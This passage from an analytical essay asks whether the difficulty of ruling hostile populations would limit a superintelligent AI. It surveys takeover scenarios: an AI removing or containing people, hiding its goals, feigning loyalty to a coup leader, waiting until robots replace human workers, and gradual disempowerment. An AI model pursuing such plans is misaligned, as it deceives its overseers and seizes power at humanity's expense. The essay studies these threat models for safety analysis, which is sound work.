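Barak and Edelman argue that if intelligence, as measured by the Swedish army's entrance tests, were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. Among the Swedish men tested, members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above average, mayors 0.6, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and doctors 1.2.

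These figures show who gets the job, but not who does it well. Voters may choose a likeable candidate for mayor over a cleverer one who would have run the town better. The list also includes no generals, so it cannot show whether intelligence matters more in war.

More generally, the differences between people may be too small for evidence of this kind to show what a far larger gap would do. Having faster runners to carry messages rarely decided a war, but the telegraph changed how armies fought. A historian who had compared only runners might have concluded that the speed of messages hardly mattered.

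Grace considers this objection and doubts that human differences are so small. In chess, the best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. She found rough guesses online that amateurs are only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Human players therefore cover a large part of the scale.

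Her answer works for chess, but chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as ability, and the best human is far from the top of the scale. Alexander reports that chess programs can now give the best players a head start of more than two pawns and still compete with them. Nobody has a comparable rating for rulers or generals. Because the range of human ability is narrow, history is a poor guide to what superintelligence would add to either task, and it neither supports nor refutes the premise.

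### Hard for humans or insensitive to intelligence

The occupations of Iraq, Algeria and Vietnam show that control is hard for humans, but they do not establish that greater intelligence wouldn't help. Control could be like multiplying two 20-digit numbers in one's head, which is extremely hard for people but which a calculator does at once. It could also be like predicting a coin toss, which is hard for people and would be no easier for a better mind.

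Reasoning ability appears to help with some parts of controlling a population more than others. A better reasoner could have avoided the mistake that McKiernan's planners made about the Iraqi police. But better reasoning wouldn't help predict which village a careful insurgent has drawn by lot, and guarding a pipeline requires someone to be there but hardly any thought.

The premise that reasoning ability helps less with control than with combat is unproven as a general claim. Its best support is that late feedback and reliance on unwritten knowledge cause more trouble for a ruler than for a general. The premise is probably true for a ruler who holds hostile towns with human staff and a fixed method. It is much less certain for an AI that could choose its own method and staff its own administration, and the avoidable mistakes in Baghdad count against the premise.

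The next step of the argument is that a superintelligence would find it easier to win wars than to rule. This could be true even if the premise, that reasoning ability helps less with control than with combat, is false. Suppose humans with certain resources win 60 per cent of their wars and control 30 per cent of the countries they conquer, while a superintelligence with the same resources wins 90 per cent and controls 75 per cent. Intelligence has then added 30 percentage points to combat and 45 to control, but the superintelligence still succeeds more often at war.

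## Whether an AI would need people to obey it

A superintelligence might find it harder to rule people than to defeat their armies, but this would limit the danger only if it had to rule them. The United States needed Iraqis to run power stations, join the police and vote because it wanted to leave behind a working and friendly country. An AI that had defeated the world's armies might not want the same things from the survivors.

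### Four aims

It might want to govern people, use their labour, ignore them while stopping them from interfering, or remove them altogether.

| Aim | Compliance it needs | Is the occupation of Iraq a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern people | Most residents obey most rules, for as long as the rule lasts | Yes, though an AI might never plan to leave |
| Use their labour | Enough skilled people keep working, and few of them commit sabotage | Partly. Germany's wartime rule over industrial Europe is closer |
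| Ignore them but prevent interference | People keep away from some places and don't build some things | No. The containment of Iraq before 2003 is closer |
| Remove them | None afterwards, perhaps a good deal beforehand | No |

An AI would want to govern people if its goals were about how they live, for example if it wanted everyone to follow a particular religion. It would then face the problems the Americans had with patrols, informers and local partners.

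An AI that only wanted labour could leave most villages alone. It would need to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running, and the ruthless conquerors Liberman studied kept industry running in the countries they occupied.

Iraq itself is an example of containment. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's weapons programmes while American and British aircraft patrolled the north and south. Saddam went on governing most of the country. Containment took far fewer troops than the later occupation, and it worked, since Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003. But the US government did not believe this, and invaded. An AI that tried to contain humanity would have the same trouble proving that nobody was hiding anything, and one hidden laboratory with a rival AI might threaten it. It would need very thorough surveillance, but it would not need anyone's help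 to run schools or courts.

An AI would not need people to obey it after it had removed them. The difficulty would come earlier, while it still relied on people who could switch it off or stop repairing its machines.

An AI might also use human labour only until machines could do the same work, and then have no further reason to keep people alive or treat them well.

### Winning without ruling

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known statement of the view that an AI would not need to rule people. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) summarizes the book as claiming that the current path to superintelligent AI "will kill everyone". Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control of such an AI by default, and expect its goals not to involve people. They think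 it would kill people because they were in the way, or because it wanted the land and energy they live on. Since no one would survive, their prediction does not depend on how hard people are to govern.

A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, open questions include how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The second question is about winning a conflict, so evidence from military occupations does little to answer it.

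Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could defeat all of humanity combined, even without superintelligence. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely costs far more to train than to run. Its owner could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run further copies.

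Karnofsky acknowledges that people could unplug the computers, but he thinks a large enough population of AIs would find human allies and a safe place to run. He assumes from the start that the AIs would coordinate against people, and leaves why they might do so for later essays. A more serious weakness is that he judges the AIs' power by the number of minds, since several hundred million remote workers could design many machines but could not replace a single broken transformer without robots or people to do it.

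### Settlers in Australia

Some writers compare a powerful AI to the British settlers in Australia, who displaced the Aboriginal population more than they governed it. Britain founded its first colony there in 1788 without a treaty, and settlers took land for sheep and cattle. Disease, killings and hunger reduced the Aboriginal population from several hundred thousand to around 100,000 by 1900. The settlers wanted the land and had brought their own workers, including about 160,000 convicts, so they mostly did not need Aboriginal people to pay taxes or staff offices.

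The British colonisation of Australia is a better comparison than Iraq for an AI that wants resources, and it shows that a population can lose nearly everything to newcomers who have little interest in ruling it. But the settlers could ignore Aboriginal people only where they had other workers. The sheep and cattle stations of the north depended on Aboriginal stockmen, which gave the stockmen the power to strike. In 1946 hundreds of them walked off stations in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, and many stayed out for three years. An AI without robots would be more like the station owners than the settlers around Sydney, because it would need human workers.

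The displacement also took more than a century, and colonial governments came to control many of the survivors closely, on reserves and missions. Newcomers may end up governing the people who remain, even if they ignored them at first.

### The period of dependence

The research group AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge needed to make them is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

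An AI would need the people who keep the power on much sooner than it would need chip engineers. A grid without operators might fail within days or weeks, while chips would wear out over years. If chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, 85 per cent still work after one year and 37 per cent after six.

An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be confident it could do them without practice. People would notice an AI running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also force or persuade the necessary people to work, though they are numerous and live all over the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else.

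One reader objected that the argument was made without really trying to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so leaves out obvious partial solutions. For instance, AIs would not have to keep the whole grid running, because a much smaller population of them might survive on solar panels and salvaged chips and grow from there. Fewer jobs would then need people, but something would still have to collect the chips and connect the panels.

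### Strikes and sabotage

As long as an AI depends on workers, they can threaten to stop working. The threat is stronger when the AI needs a larger share of the people who can do the work. If a million people have the right skills and the AI needs only 10,000, more than 99 per cent of them have to strike to leave it short of workers. If it needs 900,000, a strike by just over 10 per cent is enough.

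Strikers also need to eat, and most get food from shops that depend on the same power grid. An AI that controlled the supplies could try to outlast them, but if it starved them, it would lose people it could not replace.

Sabotage takes far fewer people. If one in 1,000 of those 10,000 workers were willing to wreck equipment, the AI would have ten saboteurs to find, and their colleagues might not report them. The Americans had the same identification problem in Iraqi villages, but cameras and sensors would work much better inside a chip factory. The damage would also be much more concentrated, because a few factories make most of the advanced chips.

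### How long depends on robots

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The milestone is a *self-sufficient AI population*, which could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair its own robots. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

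The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a less than 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss why their estimates are so far apart.

Cotra and Lee partly disagree about what holds robots back. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but they are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself.

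Durability makes an enormous difference to how many robots an AI could keep in use:

robots in use = robots made per year × years each one lasts

If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, the workforce would grow to 100 million. If each robot broke beyond repair after a week, fewer than 200,000 would be in use at any time.

Building enough robots would take years even if the robots were good. If factories started at 10,000 a year and doubled output annually, they would need a little over 13 years to make 100 million. Tripling output each year would cut this to about nine. Lee expects it to take ten to 20 years to get from a working prototype to that many cheap, repairable robots, and does not think anyone has the prototype yet. He points to a company whose delivery robots worked well on pavements six years ago but still aren't everywhere.

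Cotra's forecast depends on AI getting much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, and on companies automating chip production because it is profitable. If she is right about the companies, AI Impacts's point about detection is weaker than it seems, because an AI practising how to run a chip factory would look like a business cutting its costs. Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might invent small self-copying machines that make humanoid robots unnecessary, though nobody has built anything like this. Lee accepts that an intelligent enough AI would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades.

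An AI could stop needing most people long before it stopped needing all of them. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, but she can imagine millions of robots needing only thousands of people for the tasks the robots cannot do. Lee thinks the number would stay much higher, because somebody has to be at each mine and telephone pole. An AI that needed only a few thousand people might get by with volunteers or prisoners, and then it would make no difference if everyone else refused to work.

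In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of an industry. At *adequacy*, machines can just barely keep producing without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. An AI that had reached adequacy could survive without people but would still lose a great deal by killing or alienating them. At supremacy, it would no longer have that reason to keep them, because supporting them would take more resources than their work was worth.

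### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A person could also use AI to escape dependence on other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, for example, hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

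AI systems that replaced those troops could be loyal to a single person. A head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders even when the orders are illegal, or the head of an AI company might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack other people's systems. Afterwards the new ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and eventually replace his allies too.

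This directly challenges the premise that control depends on local cooperation. A coup leader also has advantages that no occupier of Iraq had. He speaks the language, and he inherits police records, tax offices and a population used to obeying the government. Chinese cities, where police already had officers everywhere before they bought facial recognition, are a much better comparison for his situation than Baghdad.

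The argument requires AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought says. Most of it also requires governments to have put that AI into their armies and offices. Robots would have to be able to replace soldiers, so doubts about robot hands and repairs apply here too, although a coup needs fewer robots than a whole economy does. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

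The coup leader must also be right about whom the AI will obey. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, he might take power and then lose it to the AI. Forethought thinks governments and companies could make the risk very low by testing systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. These safeguards help only if they are in place before someone powerful wants to remove them.

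### Control without conquest

AI systems might also gain control without a war or a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, much of that income would go elsewhere, leaving people with less money and influence.

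Governments would change too. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so tend to give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have less to fear from voters or strikers. No AI would need to plan any of this, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't.

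People might stay rich while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to get even food and energy, because AI-run businesses could pay more for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues write that this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The history of occupation is almost irrelevant to this scenario. Iraqis resisted foreigners who had overthrown their state. Here there is no invader to hide from or fight, and people go on obeying their own governments, which gradually matter less to them and listen to them less.

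In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks people would not accept this so quietly. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI exists.

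Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that the pressures reinforce one another, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. That explains why resistance might fail, but does not show that resistance would fail. Jedlička is right that people who lose their jobs and influence often organise. They would have to do it early, though, because strikes and taxes give them leverage only while someone still needs their work and money.

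Oil states do not all fit the argument either. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. Some Gulf monarchies have shared their wealth generously with citizens who have little political power. But all these states need human police and soldiers, so they are not evidence of what a government would do if it needed nobody.

### Fighting or making terms

People and AI systems with conflicting goals might also make a deal. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of bargaining to this possibility. Two sides want the same resources, and war destroys a share *d* of them. If *p* is the chance that the AI wins and takes everything that is left, each side can expect these shares from fighting:

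AI: *p* × (1 − *d*)

People: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)

The two shares add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful division can always give both sides more than war. If each side has an even chance and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both.

Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks two of the usual reasons would be especially strong between people and AI. The first is disagreement about who would win. In this example, if each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 0.56, and no division can satisfy both. AI abilities are hard to measure, there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from, and many people might refuse to believe that a machine could beat them.

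The second reason is that the AI would probably keep getting stronger, so people could not trust it to honour today's terms. If the resources produce one unit a year for ten years, people with an even chance of winning can expect 4 units from fighting now. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent after the first year, it will then need to offer people only 0.08 units a year to make peace better for them than war. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would get only 1.72 units in total, so they would do better to fight at once. The AI may foresee this and attack first.

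Goldstein adds that a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI might have no civilians or territory of its own. His remedies include better tests of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, trade, and political rights for AI systems. He also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect.

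The model covers AI that is roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein says it does not apply to AI that is dramatically stronger, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. A much stronger AI would concede little in a bargain. If it had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, people could keep at most about 2 per cent in any deal it would accept.

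The difficulty of controlling people matters more in this model than in the arguments about extinction. An AI that needs human workers would lose much of what it was fighting for if they died or refused to work, which raises *d* and gives people better terms. But each new robot reduces the AI's need for workers and so lowers *d*. People would have the most bargaining power early on, when they have the least reason to trust that the AI will still need them later.

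### Which dangers remain

The difficulty of controlling people counts most against a sudden takeover by an AI that still depends on millions of them. Such an AI would have to keep unwilling engineers and miners working in many countries, and a few saboteurs could do great damage. Cotra thinks an AI might still manage this, and conquerors have made hostile workers produce for years, so the difficulty makes such a takeover less likely but not impossible. The same difficulty is a reason to doubt that an AI could closely govern hostile populations through human staff.

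An AI that could plan well would probably see the same problem and wait, if it expected people to keep building robots for it. While it waited, people might discover its plans or build a rival. But any protection people get from its need for workers would last only as long as that need, which could be less than ten years if Cotra is right or several decades if Lee is.

Once machines can do the work, the failure in Iraq is almost no evidence about whether an AI could remove people or take the resources they live on. Keeping people alive but powerless would still require surveillance, but it would take far less cooperation from them than governing would. A coup leader with loyal machines would avoid most of an occupier's problems, and gradual disempowerment would avoid nearly all of them, because people would already be obeying.

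The difficulty of controlling a population limits the danger from a superintelligence only if the AI needs many people to obey it. Whether it needs them depends on its goals and on what its machines can do, and the history of military occupations provides no evidence about either.
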